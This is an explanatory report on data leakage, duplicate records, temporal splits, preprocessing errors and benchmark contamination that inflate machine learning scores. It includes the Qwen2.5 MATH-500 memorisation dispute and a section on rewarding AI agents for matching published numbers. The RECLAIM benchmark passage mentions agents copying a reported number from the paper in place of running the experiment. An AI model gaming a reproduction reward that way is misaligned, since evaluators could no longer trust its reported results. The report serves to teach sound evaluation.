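# Data leakage and evaluation bugs behind machine learning results that were never correct

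## What a test score measures and how a wrong one can still reproduce

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. A model for reading chest X-rays, for instance, learns from old X-rays with known diagnoses and then has to work on new patients. Researchers report a model's performance as a score, such as the percentage of cases it gets right. Other researchers use these scores to choose their methods, and in medicine, political science and many other fields, researchers present them as evidence for scientific claims. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) call research "ML-based science" when it bases a scientific claim on a model's performance.

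Some published scores were already wrong when they were published. Information about the test answers had reached the model, the authors had used the test cases to choose what to report, or their scoring program computed something other than the metric named in the paper. Anyone who reruns the authors' code may well get exactly the published number again, because the rerun repeats the same error.

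### What the score estimates

The quantity of interest is performance on cases that nobody has seen yet. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write it as an expected loss. Let X and Y be the inputs and answers in the training data, let f̂ be the model that the fitting procedure returns, and let ℓ be a loss function, which charges for each mistake (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, if accuracy is the concern). The out-of-sample error is then

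Err_XY = E[ ℓ( f̂(X_new), Y_new ) | X, Y ]

or in words, the average loss of this particular fitted model on new cases from the same population. With the 0-or-1 loss, accuracy is one minus this error.

Researchers can't compute that average because it covers the whole population, so they estimate it by holding out some cases, fitting the model to the rest, and scoring it on the held-out cases. If there are m independent test cases and the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy has mean p and standard error √(p(1 − p)/m). For a true accuracy of 82% and 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so about 95% of measurements fall between 79.6% and 84.4%.

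A test score estimates how well a model will do on new cases only if the test cases played no part in building the model. A program that stores every training example with its answer, and flips a coin for any other case, will get 100% of stored cases right on a yes-or-no task and about 50% of new ones. If the test cases are among the stored ones, it scores 100%, which doesn't show how it will do on new cases. Real models memorise less completely, but testing them on cases they were trained on still inflates their scores.

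A test score can mislead even if the model was never fitted on the test cases, because a researcher's decisions can also carry information from them into the model. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, points out that changing a model after seeing its score on the holdout data (another name for the test set) makes the model depend on those data, which removes the justification for trusting the score. Careful work therefore divides the data three ways. The researcher fits the model on the training set, chooses between versions of it using the validation set, and leaves the test set untouched until one final measurement. Benchmark competitions use a looser form of the same idea. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes it as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on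 the test set.

When a dataset is small, a single held-out test set gives an imprecise score. If a study with 200 patients holds out 40 of them and measures 82% accuracy, the standard error is about six percentage points, which is too large to support many conclusions. K-fold cross-validation uses every patient as a test case once. The researcher randomly divides the data into K equal parts, or folds, often ten. With ten folds, each in turn serves as the test set for a model fitted on the other nine, and the estimate is the average loss over all 200 patients. As with a single split, any step that learns from the data must use only the training data, so it has to be rerun in each round on the nine training folds.

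Cross-validation has limits even when done correctly. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models fitted on many hypothetical training sets, rather than the error of the model actually fitted. In that setting, once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This might matter to a hospital about to install a particular model, but a researcher comparing methods mostly wants the average.

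The standard formula for cross-validation confidence intervals understates the uncertainty, because each data point helps to train some models and test another, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A correctly computed score on a small dataset can therefore be off by several points through chance alone, so a modest gap between two evaluations is not enough to show that either is faulty.

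Accuracy also misleads when one of the answers is rare. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the preprint of their 2023 paper, describes a civil war dataset in which a rule that always predicts peace is right in 86.1% of cases. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a model gives two countries that went to war the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three that stayed at peace 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The war case scores higher in five of the six war–peace pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, so the rule that always predicts peace gets 0.5, the same as chance. A perfect ranking gets 1.

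### Data leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not exist in the population that the paper makes its claim about, so a model that exploits it usually looks better in the paper than it would be in use. This report uses a working definition that also covers the researcher's choices. Leakage is any route by which information that would not be available in real use reaches the model or its selection and raises the measured score. A leaky pipeline is a sequence of data preparation, training and scoring that contains such a route, and a clean pipeline is the same sequence without it. Inflation is the score from the faulty evaluation minus the score from a correct evaluation of the same method.

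Their taxonomy has three families and eight types.

| Family | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on the data they fitted it on. |
| | Preprocessing on both sets | Researchers fill in missing values, or add synthetic cases of a rare class, before they split the data. |
| | Feature selection on both sets | Researchers pick input variables partly by how well these predict the test answers. |
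| | Duplicates | Copies of the same record sit in both sets. |
| Illegitimate features | No subdivision | An input stands in for the answer, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. |
| Test set not drawn from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | A model that should forecast the future trains on data from after the test period. |
| | Non-independence | Training and test cases come from the same people, while the claim concerns new people. |
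| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism. |

Readers have to judge each family of leakage differently. Poor separation is a procedural error, and a reader can often check for it in the code. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on what a doctor or an analyst would know at the moment of prediction. Judging that takes knowledge of the field, so Kapoor and Narayanan don't subdivide this family. Whether the test set comes from the right population depends on what the paper claims. Putting one tissue sample from a patient in the training set and another in the test set is leakage if the paper claims to predict mutations in new patients, but harmless if it claims only to recognise further samples from patients already in its data.

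Sampling bias is the type of leakage that least fits the name. Leaving borderline cases out of a test set makes the test too easy, but no information leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count it as leakage. They include it because it has the same cause, a spurious correlation between inputs and outcome, and the same effect, a score that is too high. That is a reasonable ground for putting it on a checklist.

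Some wrong scores fall outside the taxonomy. The evaluation code, which loads the test data, compares predictions with answers and computes the metric, can contain a bug even when nothing is wrong with the model.

### Reproducible and correct

Suppose a team trains a model to recognise a skin disease and publishes an accuracy of 94%. The team doesn't know that many patients appear twice in the data file, and that the random split has put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. A second group downloads the code and data, runs them, and also gets 94%. A third group removes the duplicates, fits the same kind of model in the same way, tests it on 1,000 patients who are not in the training set, and gets 82%.

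The rerun had little chance of coming out differently, because it used the same file, split and evaluation code, and so contained the same duplicates. If the code leaves the random seed free (the number that fixes the program's random choices), repeated runs will vary a little around 94%, say between 93% and 95%. A hundred reruns would measure the leaky pipeline's average score very precisely, but that average would still be about 94%, not the correct 82%. Rerunning shows how much the score varies by chance, but it can't reveal the 12 points of inflation. Those 12 points are about ten times the standard error of a test on 1,000 patients, so chance does not explain them. The second group has confirmed that the pipeline produces a score of 94%, but the claim that the model recognises the disease in 94% of new patients is still false.

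Real papers show the same pattern. Yu Wang's 2019 comparison of models for predicting the onset of civil war reported an AUROC of 0.92 for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and 0.80 for the best of three older logistic regressions. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analysis and matched both scores to two decimals. When they then corrected a fault in how the dataset's missing values had been filled in, the random forest fell to 0.78, below the logistic regression's 0.81.

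The corrected figure in that case also depends on the evaluation. Cross-validation shuffles the years, so a model can train on later years than those it is tested on, which a forecaster cannot do. When the years after 1988 were used as a separate test set, the random forest scored 0.73 and the logistic regression 0.80, though this version also left out one variable that was missing from every test row. A score is therefore correct only for a stated claim. Kapoor and Narayanan add that correcting a paper's errors does not mean they endorse its other choices. They judge what counts as an error by the consensus of the field, as found in textbooks, and give their own arguments where there is no consensus.

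Researchers have no agreed definition of reproducibility. Many call a result reproducible if running the original code on the original data gives the same result, which is usually called computational reproducibility. Kapoor and Narayanan also require that the code and data be available and the analysis be correct. They argue that under the narrower definition, a bug in the code would not make a result irreproducible, because rerunning the code would give the same wrong result. They would call a result irreproducible if it has bugs or other errors of analysis that change or challenge the paper's findings, but not if the errors are too minor to affect those findings.

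The wider usage can be inconvenient even if one accepts the reasoning, because it gives one word to two properties that the skin disease example separates. It is clearer to say that a score "reproduces" if the same number comes out again, and that it is "correct" if a sound evaluation of the same method would yield that number. An incorrect score also does not settle the scientific question. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, explains that a reproducibility failure shows that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than the authors asserted, but does not show that the claim is wrong.

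### The matching reward

The difference between the two properties takes on a new use once the party doing the rerunning is an AI agent, a language model that can write and execute code by itself. Suppose somebody asks an agent to obtain a published number again and pays it by how close it comes. The published number is then the reproduction target, and the simplest rule of payment, the matching reward, is

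R = 1 if |a − p| ≤ τ, and R = 0 otherwise,

where a is the agent's number, p is the published number and τ is the tolerance.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses a rule of this form as the core of its grading. It measures agents rather than training them, and it covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The benchmark fixes one result from each paper before any agent starts. For one paper, the result is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, and a run succeeds if the agent reaches that accuracy, within tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself. A second language model also traces each reported number back to the execution behind it, and an agent that copies the number from the paper gets zero.

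These additional checks concern where a came from. None of the formula's three terms, a, p and τ, is the value that a correct evaluation would give; in the skin disease example, the formula does not include the 82%. A reproduction target is wrong if a correct evaluation of the same method would not yield it, but the formula applies in the same way to wrong and right targets. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own benchmark. They write that separating the agents' errors from errors in the papers would take an exhaustive human reproduction, which they did not attempt because of the effort and the difficulty of confirming the intended practice with every paper's authors. Even then, the humans would have to examine each evaluation as well as rerun it.

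## Overlap between training and test data, and features that contain the answer

Examining an evaluation, rather than just rerunning it, requires finding out how the test cases relate to the training cases. The training data may contain copies of test records or other records of the same people. A random split may have let the model train on days that come after the ones it has to predict. One of the model's inputs may reveal the answer, and a language model's training data may include test questions from the web.

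### Duplicate records

Suppose a share d of the test items have copies in the training set, the model recalls the label of every one of them from training, and its accuracy on the other items is A. The observed accuracy is then

A_obs = d + (1 − d)A

With d = 0.3 and A = 0.70, this gives 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79. The inflation is d(1 − A), or nine points here, and is larger for weaker models. The same duplicates would add 15 points to a model with a true accuracy of 0.50, but only three to one with 0.90. Duplicates can also rank methods in the wrong order. A method with a true accuracy of 0.72 that memorises nothing scores 0.72, so it ranks below the method with a true accuracy of 0.70 that memorises everything and scores 0.79.

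The share d depends on the split as well as the data. If a test record has one duplicate, that duplicate is in the training data about nine times in ten with ten-fold cross-validation, and about eight times in ten with a single split that uses 80% of the data for training. If each duplicated record has several copies, nearly every one that lands in the test set has a match in training.

*In the AI science boom, beware* (Moseley, 2024) describes how Moseley's laboratory reviewed models that predict a molecule's metabolic pathways from its structure. Three of the papers used the same dataset, from the Japanese database KEGG, and more than 1,700 of its 6,648 entries appeared more than once. When the laboratory removed the duplicates and applied the published methods again, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.82. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the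 share of actual positives it finds.) If a quarter of the test entries had copies in the training data, the formula above would raise 0.82 only to about 0.87. The formula is exact only for accuracy, so for other metrics it is more reliable for the direction of the error than for its size.

To prevent overlap, researchers can delete duplicates before splitting the data, or put all copies of a record on the same side of the split. A program can find exact copies easily. Near duplicates, such as a cropped version of the same photograph, are harder to find because somebody has to decide how similar two records must be to count as duplicates.

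Sometimes researchers create the near duplicates themselves. A June 2023 paper, covered by *Scientific American* and *Axios*, claimed that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. The researchers had measured how 33 listeners reacted to 24 songs and averaged the measurements across listeners, which left 24 rows with three features each. They then oversampled the data, generating 10,000 synthetic rows from these 24, before splitting the rows into training and test sets.

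That makes about 417 synthetic rows per song, so almost any test row had hundreds of closely related rows in the training set. In the formula, d is therefore close to 1, and the observed accuracy is close to 100% whatever A is. Researchers at Princeton found that they could reach 100% on the synthetic data. When they corrected the error and tested the models on the original data, accuracy was little better than random. They do not report the exact figure, but it would be imprecise anyway. Even if each of the 24 songs served once as a test case, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Splitting the songs first and oversampling only the training songs would have prevented the leak.

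### Several records from one person or one family

A training record and a test record can differ and still be too closely related for a fair test. In 2021, Liu and Szirányi published a system that lets a rescue drone recognise ten gestures, including "attention" and "cancel". Software finds 18 points on the body in each video frame, and a small neural network classifies the resulting skeleton. They reported accuracies above 99% on both the training and test sets.

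"Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation" used data from six people, with a random 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, points out that such a split puts the same people in both sets. The network can then learn the body proportions and habits of these six people, which don't help it recognise a stranger's gestures. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical. If each frame is assigned to the test set independently with probability 0.1, both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set only 1% of the time, so about 99% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

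Varga offers other signs of leakage, but they are weaker evidence than the split itself. Test accuracy stayed slightly above training accuracy throughout, though a clean split can produce the same pattern in Keras, the software library the authors used. Keras averages training accuracy over a whole pass through the data, while the network is still improving, and measures test accuracy at the end of the pass. Varga also showed the curves to three language models, and all three reported signs of leakage. But his prompt had asked them to look for leakage, and he does not treat their agreement as proof.

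Because of this overlap, the 99% accuracy is not a reliable measure of how well the model would work on new people. To find out how far the accuracy would fall, the researcher would have to split the data by person, training on five people, testing on the sixth, and repeating this until each of the six has been the test case. The result would still be based on only six people, even though they supplied thousands of frames.

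Proteins can be related too, because new genes often evolve from copies of old ones. In *Nature Communications*, Kim and colleagues used a language-model architecture, trained on 22 million enzymes, to predict the functions of about 450 uncharacterized enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli*. They chose three of these predictions at random, tested them in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

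One of the three concerned a gene called yciO, which the paper credited with the same function as a related gene, TsaC. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied both genes more than a decade earlier and knew this was wrong. Thomas (2025) describes her findings in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*. *E. coli* needs TsaC even when yciO is present and highly active, and the activity that Kim and colleagues measured for yciO was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of TsaC. When de Crécy-Lagard and her co-authors checked the rest of the list, they found 135 of the "new" results already in UniProt, the public database behind the training set. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions up to 12 times, which is implausible for a single bacterium. These two groups make up about 63% of the list. Other predictions contradicted basic biology,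 such as one that labelled a gene as making mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

The evidence that leakage inflated the test score is incomplete, although this case is often cited as an example of it. The 135 known results undermine the claim of novelty, but they don't show that the score was too high. Thomas writes only that there may have been leakage, and gives no corrected score. A common safeguard for protein data is to group the sequences by similarity and hold out whole groups, so that no test protein has a close relative in training. Even with this safeguard, every test enzyme must have a known function, or nobody could score the prediction. The 450 enzymes were interesting because their functions were unknown, and de Crécy-Lagard and her co-authors argue that a model trained on labelled examples cannot discover a function that none of its labels describes.

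### Random splits of data ordered in time

Electricity demand, share prices and hospital admissions on one day resemble those on the days around it. If a researcher splits such data at random, most test days have the day before and the day after in the training set. A model that receives the date, or any slowly changing input that reveals the date, can then estimate the test day's value from the days on either side, whereas a forecaster in real use never has data from the day after.

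Suppose a quantity moves each day by an independent random step with variance σ². The best forecast for h days ahead is today's value, and its error has variance hσ². If the values for the day before and the day after are both known, the best estimate for the day in between is their average, and its error has variance σ²/2. For a model meant to forecast 30 days ahead, a test on a random split therefore understates the typical error by a factor of √60, or about 7.7. Few real series behave exactly like this, but knowing both neighbours is an advantage in general.

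To keep later information out of training, researchers can split the data by date, training on records from before a cut-off and testing on records from after it. If the outcome takes time to observe, they also need a gap between the two periods. For example, if the task is to predict whether patients return to hospital within 30 days, the outcome for someone who left a week before the cut-off depends partly on events in the test period, so the training set should leave out patients who left in the last 30 days before the cut-off. A single cut-off gives only one test period, which might be unusual, so researchers often move the cut-off forward several times and refit the model each time.

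Scores usually fall under such a split, but leaked information about the future doesn't account for all of the drop. The civil war models in the previous section scored lower on the years after 1988 than in cross-validation, and wars in those years may have been harder to predict from earlier ones. A forecaster would have faced the same difficulty, so the lower score is still the right one for a claim about forecasting.

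### Features that contain the answer

A model can also receive the answer as one of its inputs, as with the blood-pressure drugs in the taxonomy above. Hospital records contain many such columns because staff keep adding to a patient's record after the diagnosis.

Suppose a model has to predict pneumonia at admission, and the data include a column for whether the patient received a certain antibiotic. If 90% of the patients with pneumonia received it and 5% of the others did, that column alone gives an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. At admission, nobody has received the drug yet, so the column has the same value for every patient and its AUROC is 0.5.

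None of the splits described so far would catch this, because the antibiotic column is as informative about new patients in later years as about patients in the training set, provided that somebody fills it in before the model runs. Researchers can prevent the leak by keeping only what each patient's record contained when the prediction would be made. This requires a time stamp for every entry, and many public datasets have none.

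Even with time stamps, it takes judgement to decide whether some features are leakage. A doctor who suspects a disease will order a test for it, so the order itself predicts the disease before any result comes back. The order is a fair input for a tool that helps doctors after they have ordered tests, but it is leakage in a tool meant to screen patients whom no doctor has seen.

Predicting court decisions from published judgments raises the same problem. A judgment usually sets out the facts before the result, but the court writes the facts section after it has decided, and may dwell on the facts that support its decision. A model given that section can learn from this selection, and from stock phrases that tend to go with one outcome. It may then sort finished judgments well, which can be useful to a legal archive, but be unable to forecast pending cases. Deleting the verdict from the text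 leaves these other clues in place. A test of forecasting needs documents that existed before the decision, such as the parties' filings, and should use cases decided after those in the training set.

### Test questions in a language model's pretraining text

Before developers tune a language model for particular tasks, they pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Benchmark questions are also on the web, often next to their solutions, so the pretraining text may include the test. Researchers call this overlap contamination. An outside researcher cannot undo it by splitting the benchmark, because the model was trained on the questions before the researcher's work began.

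In 2025 contamination became the subject of a dispute about Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The dispute concerned a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program pays 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the better-paid answers more likely. In the common variant GRPO, what counts is an answer's reward relative to the rest of its group,

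A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If a coin flip decides each reward, this quantity averages zero for both right and wrong answers, so one would expect the model to learn nothing.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that certain models improved even when trained with random rewards. In the conference version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that most of the benefit of such training has little to do with whether the rewards are correct.

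Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.50 can move between 0.40 and 0.60. Random rewards push it up and down, and the corrections at the two limits roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the correction at the lower limit acts, and it pushes the probability up. Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which on this account is a useful habit from pretraining, such as working through a problem in program code.

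Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept much of this mechanism but argue that it strengthens memory of the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. One prompt broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continued with the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly.

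Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions in LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model, and answered 2% of them correctly. The American AIME competition offers a closer comparison because its style changes little from year to year. The model completed 20% of the 2024 problems (six of 30) and none of the 30 from 2025. These are small samples, but the difference fits the other results. Together, the results make it hard to doubt that Qwen2.5 had seen much of MATH-500. If it recalled the answers to 54% of the problems and had a true accuracy of 50% on the rest, the duplicate formula would give an observed accuracy of 77%.

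To test whether contamination also explains the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on calculations of five and ten steps. They generated the problems at random, so no model could have seen them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which are given for wrong answers, made performance collapse.

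This experiment shows that random rewards don't improve reasoning in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and the experiment also needed a graded reward instead of the all-or-nothing one because the answers had many decimals. According to the paper, the typical token probability on the ten-step problems is around 0.5, where clipping has little effect. A model that assigned high probabilities to its tokens for a reason other than memorization might still gain from random rewards. A sharper test would use new competition problems that are about as easy for the model as those in MATH-500.

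Part of the reported gain may come from the prompt format rather than from learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when questions are in the official chat format than when they are in plain text. Training in that format, even with random rewards, helps the model handle it, and much of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought it up to its original plain-text performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

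Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the contamination account in a December 2025 reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models and conclude that contamination alone cannot explain them. They also derive bounds on the effect of clipping and argue that it is too weak to teach the model anything directly, although it makes the output less varied. The QwQ result is weaker evidence than it seems, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5 and may share its pretraining text. The Llama result is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who saw little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The two groups may not have used comparable versions of Llama, since Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which learn from the outputs of another model. Chen and colleagues' tests also rely mainly on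 MATH-500. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that it claims switch the model from reasoning to recall during training with spurious rewards. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes the point in dispute, because a model that had learned to reason better, or had only learned the answer format, would show the same change. Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, and the conference version still attributes the gains to behaviours learned in pretraining.

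Whoever is right about the mechanism, the safest course for anyone who wants to use a score is to test on questions written after the developer collected the pretraining text, or newly generated for each evaluation, and to try models from more than one developer. New questions don't stay new for long, because they also end up on the web once somebody publishes them.

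## Preprocessing the data before splitting it

Even when every test case is new, a researcher can leak test data into the model during preprocessing, which includes putting the features on a common scale, filling in missing values and dropping unhelpful columns. Most of these steps compute something from the data, such as an average. If the researcher runs them on the whole dataset before splitting it, the test rows influence the training data. To avoid this, the researcher splits the data first, computes these values from the training rows alone, and applies them unchanged to the test rows.

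The size of the inflation depends largely on whether a step uses the labels (the correct answers) of the test rows.

| Step, run on all rows | What it computes from the test rows | Does it use their labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation of each feature | No |
| Filling in missing values | The median of each feature, or a model that predicts the missing values | Not for a median, but a model may use them |
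| Feature selection | The correlation of each feature with the answer | Yes |
| Oversampling with SMOTE | Artificial rows between existing rows of a rare class | Yes, to find the rare class |
| Target encoding | The average answer in each category | Yes |

### What each step takes from the test rows

Scaling subtracts a feature's mean from every value and divides by its standard deviation, so that income in dollars and age in years have similar ranges. It has no effect on some models, such as random forests, which only compare each feature with thresholds that scale along with the data.

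For other models, the leak matters only if the dataset is very small. Suppose a feature has variance σ² and the researcher computes its mean from n rows. The expected squared distance from this mean is σ²(1 − 1/n) for a row used to compute it and σ²(1 + 1/n) for a new row. A leaky evaluation includes the test rows in the mean, whereas the cases a model receives in real use are new. The two distances differ by 2σ²/n, which is 20% of σ² with ten rows and 0.1% with 2,000.

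The simplest way to impute (fill in) missing values is to use the feature's median. A median computed over all rows uses the test rows but not their labels, so the same reasoning applies. Other methods train a model to predict each missing value from the other columns. If the label is one of those columns, the imputed values in the test rows depend on the test labels, which is a much more serious leak.

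SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, adds artificial examples of a rare class. It takes a rare row x, picks another rare row x′ from among its nearest neighbours, and creates a new row at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x + u(x′ − x), with u random between 0 and 1.

Suppose 30 of 300 patients have a disease, and a researcher balances the classes by adding 240 synthetic patients before an 80/20 split. As with the hit songs in the previous section, almost every real patient with the disease in the test set has closely related data in the training set, in this case synthetic patients derived from them. About 89% of the test cases with the disease are synthetic, so the score is a poor measure of how well the model works on real patients.

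Vandewiele and colleagues showed in 2021 that oversampling before the split inflates the AUROC on datasets with a rare class. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021) includes a table that lists pitfalls in 21 of the 24 medical papers they reviewed. The table describes these pitfalls only as incorrect splits and data leakage, so some of the 21 papers may not have oversampled before the split.

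Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in that category. If the researcher computes the average over all rows, each test row's encoding includes its own label. Suppose the categories are unrelated to the outcome, half of all rows are positive, and every category has c rows. The expected encoding is then 1/2 + 1/(2c) for a positive row and 1/2 − 1/(2c) for a negative one. With five rows per category, the encoded column alone has an AUROC of about 0.75, when it should have 0.5. With 50 rows, the AUROC is still 0.58.

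Splitting the data by person, the previous section's remedy for related records, doesn't stop this leak. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and kept all of a patient's rows on the same side of the split. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Korkmaz then added a column with each patient's average outcome over all rows, and the AUROC rose to 0.92. If the averages had been computed from the training rows alone, every test patient would have received the same overall training average, which can't help to rank them.

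### Feature selection on pure noise

Feature selection keeps the columns that seem most useful and drops the rest. In 2002 it was already a known danger in cancer research, where a study might measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tumour samples. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that choosing genes using all the samples before cross-validation makes the estimated error far too low.

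The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, illustrates the problem with random data. The example has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 random features unrelated to the classes, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The researcher picks the 100 features that correlate best with the class over all 50 samples, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only these features and gets an error of about 3%. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, warns against a similar procedure that selects 20 of 1,000 gene measurements taken from each of 200 people.

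One might expect chance correlations to vanish on held-out samples, as they would on new ones. To see why they don't, let y_i be +1 or −1 depending on the class of sample i, let x_ij be its value of feature j, with variance 1, and measure the association between feature and class by

s_j = (1/50) Σ y_i x_ij.

For a noise feature, s_j has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the 100 with the strongest associations have |s_j| above about 0.33, with an average of about 0.38.

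Each s_j is the average of y_i x_ij over all 50 samples, including those that cross-validation later holds out. Since the selection treated all the samples alike, y_i x_ij has the same expected value, s_j, in held-out and training samples. Each selected feature is therefore shifted towards the held-out sample's correct class by an average of 0.38 standard deviations.

A single lean of that size helps a classifier little, but there are 100 of them. If a classifier adds up the selected features, flipping the sign of those with a negative association, the leans sum to about 38 while the random variation has a standard deviation of only about 10, so it would almost never be wrong on a held-out sample. The textbook uses a less efficient classifier, which copies the class of the most similar training sample, and still gets an error of 3%.

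If the researcher instead repeats the selection in each round using only the training samples, the chosen features still look good in training. But the held-out samples had no influence on the choice, so the expected value of y_i x_ij is zero for those samples and the error returns to about 50%. Both versions cross-validate the classifier properly, so a paper that selected features on the full dataset could look sound if it described the cross-validation in detail and mentioned the selection only as a preparatory step.

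### How large the inflation is on ordinary datasets

The noise example is an extreme case. Two preprints from 2026 measure the effect of the same mistakes on more typical data. Both report the change in AUROC between a leaky and a clean pipeline on the same splits.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran five-fold cross-validation with and without each leak on 2,047 public tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features. When done on all rows, scaling, removing outliers, and numbering categories without looking at the outcome each changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001. Compressing the features and calibrating the predicted probabilities each changed it by about 0.001. When Roth combined scaling, category numbering and compression on all rows, the leaky score was 0.007 lower than the clean one. Even with only 50 rows, scaling added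 just 0.005.

Target encoding on all rows inflated scores by 0.021 across 1,208 datasets with categories. For oversampling before the split, Roth reports standardized effects, meaning the average change divided by its standard deviation across datasets. On 777 datasets with a rare class, the effect was 0.55 for SMOTE and 0.56 for plain copying of rare rows. Placing artificial rows between real ones, as SMOTE does, therefore protects against inflation no better than copying. In a separate oversampling experiment, the inflation fell from 0.247 at 50 rows to 0.069 at 2,000.

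Duplicates affected some models much more than others. The formula in the previous section assumed that a model recalls the label of every duplicated row, and Roth's results show how much that depends on the model's ability to memorise single rows. With 10% duplication, the standardized effect was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which treats the features as unrelated, and 0.44 for logistic regression. It was 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly.

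Selecting by test score, which favors lucky results, had the largest effects for typical datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test set added 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.045.

These selection figures need more caution than the preprocessing ones. The clean pipeline picked one configuration at random, so part of the 0.040 is a real improvement from choosing a better model. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the difference at the median dataset size, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows. With only one configuration to choose from, both pipelines should have scored the same on average, yet the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise, but over 2,047 datasets it is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the two pipelines must have differed in some other systematic way. The seed figure is uncertain too, because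 another experiment in the same paper found a gain of only 0.016 for the best of ten seeds with random forests, and zero with logistic regression.

Roth is the only author, had not yet released the raw results, and discloses that a language model was a principal tool for the writing, analysis and programming, so independent results are valuable. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) provides a smaller set, with code and raw results. Sharma tested five leaks on six public and two synthetic datasets, with three kinds of model and five random splits, for a total of 600 paired runs.

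| Leak | Change in AUROC, Roth | Change in AUROC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all rows | 0.000 | −0.0001 |
| Median imputation on all rows | not reported | −0.0011 |
| Feature selection on all rows | +0.001 at typical sizes, +0.018 with many features per row | +0.0193 |
| Target encoding on all rows | +0.021 | +0.0242 |
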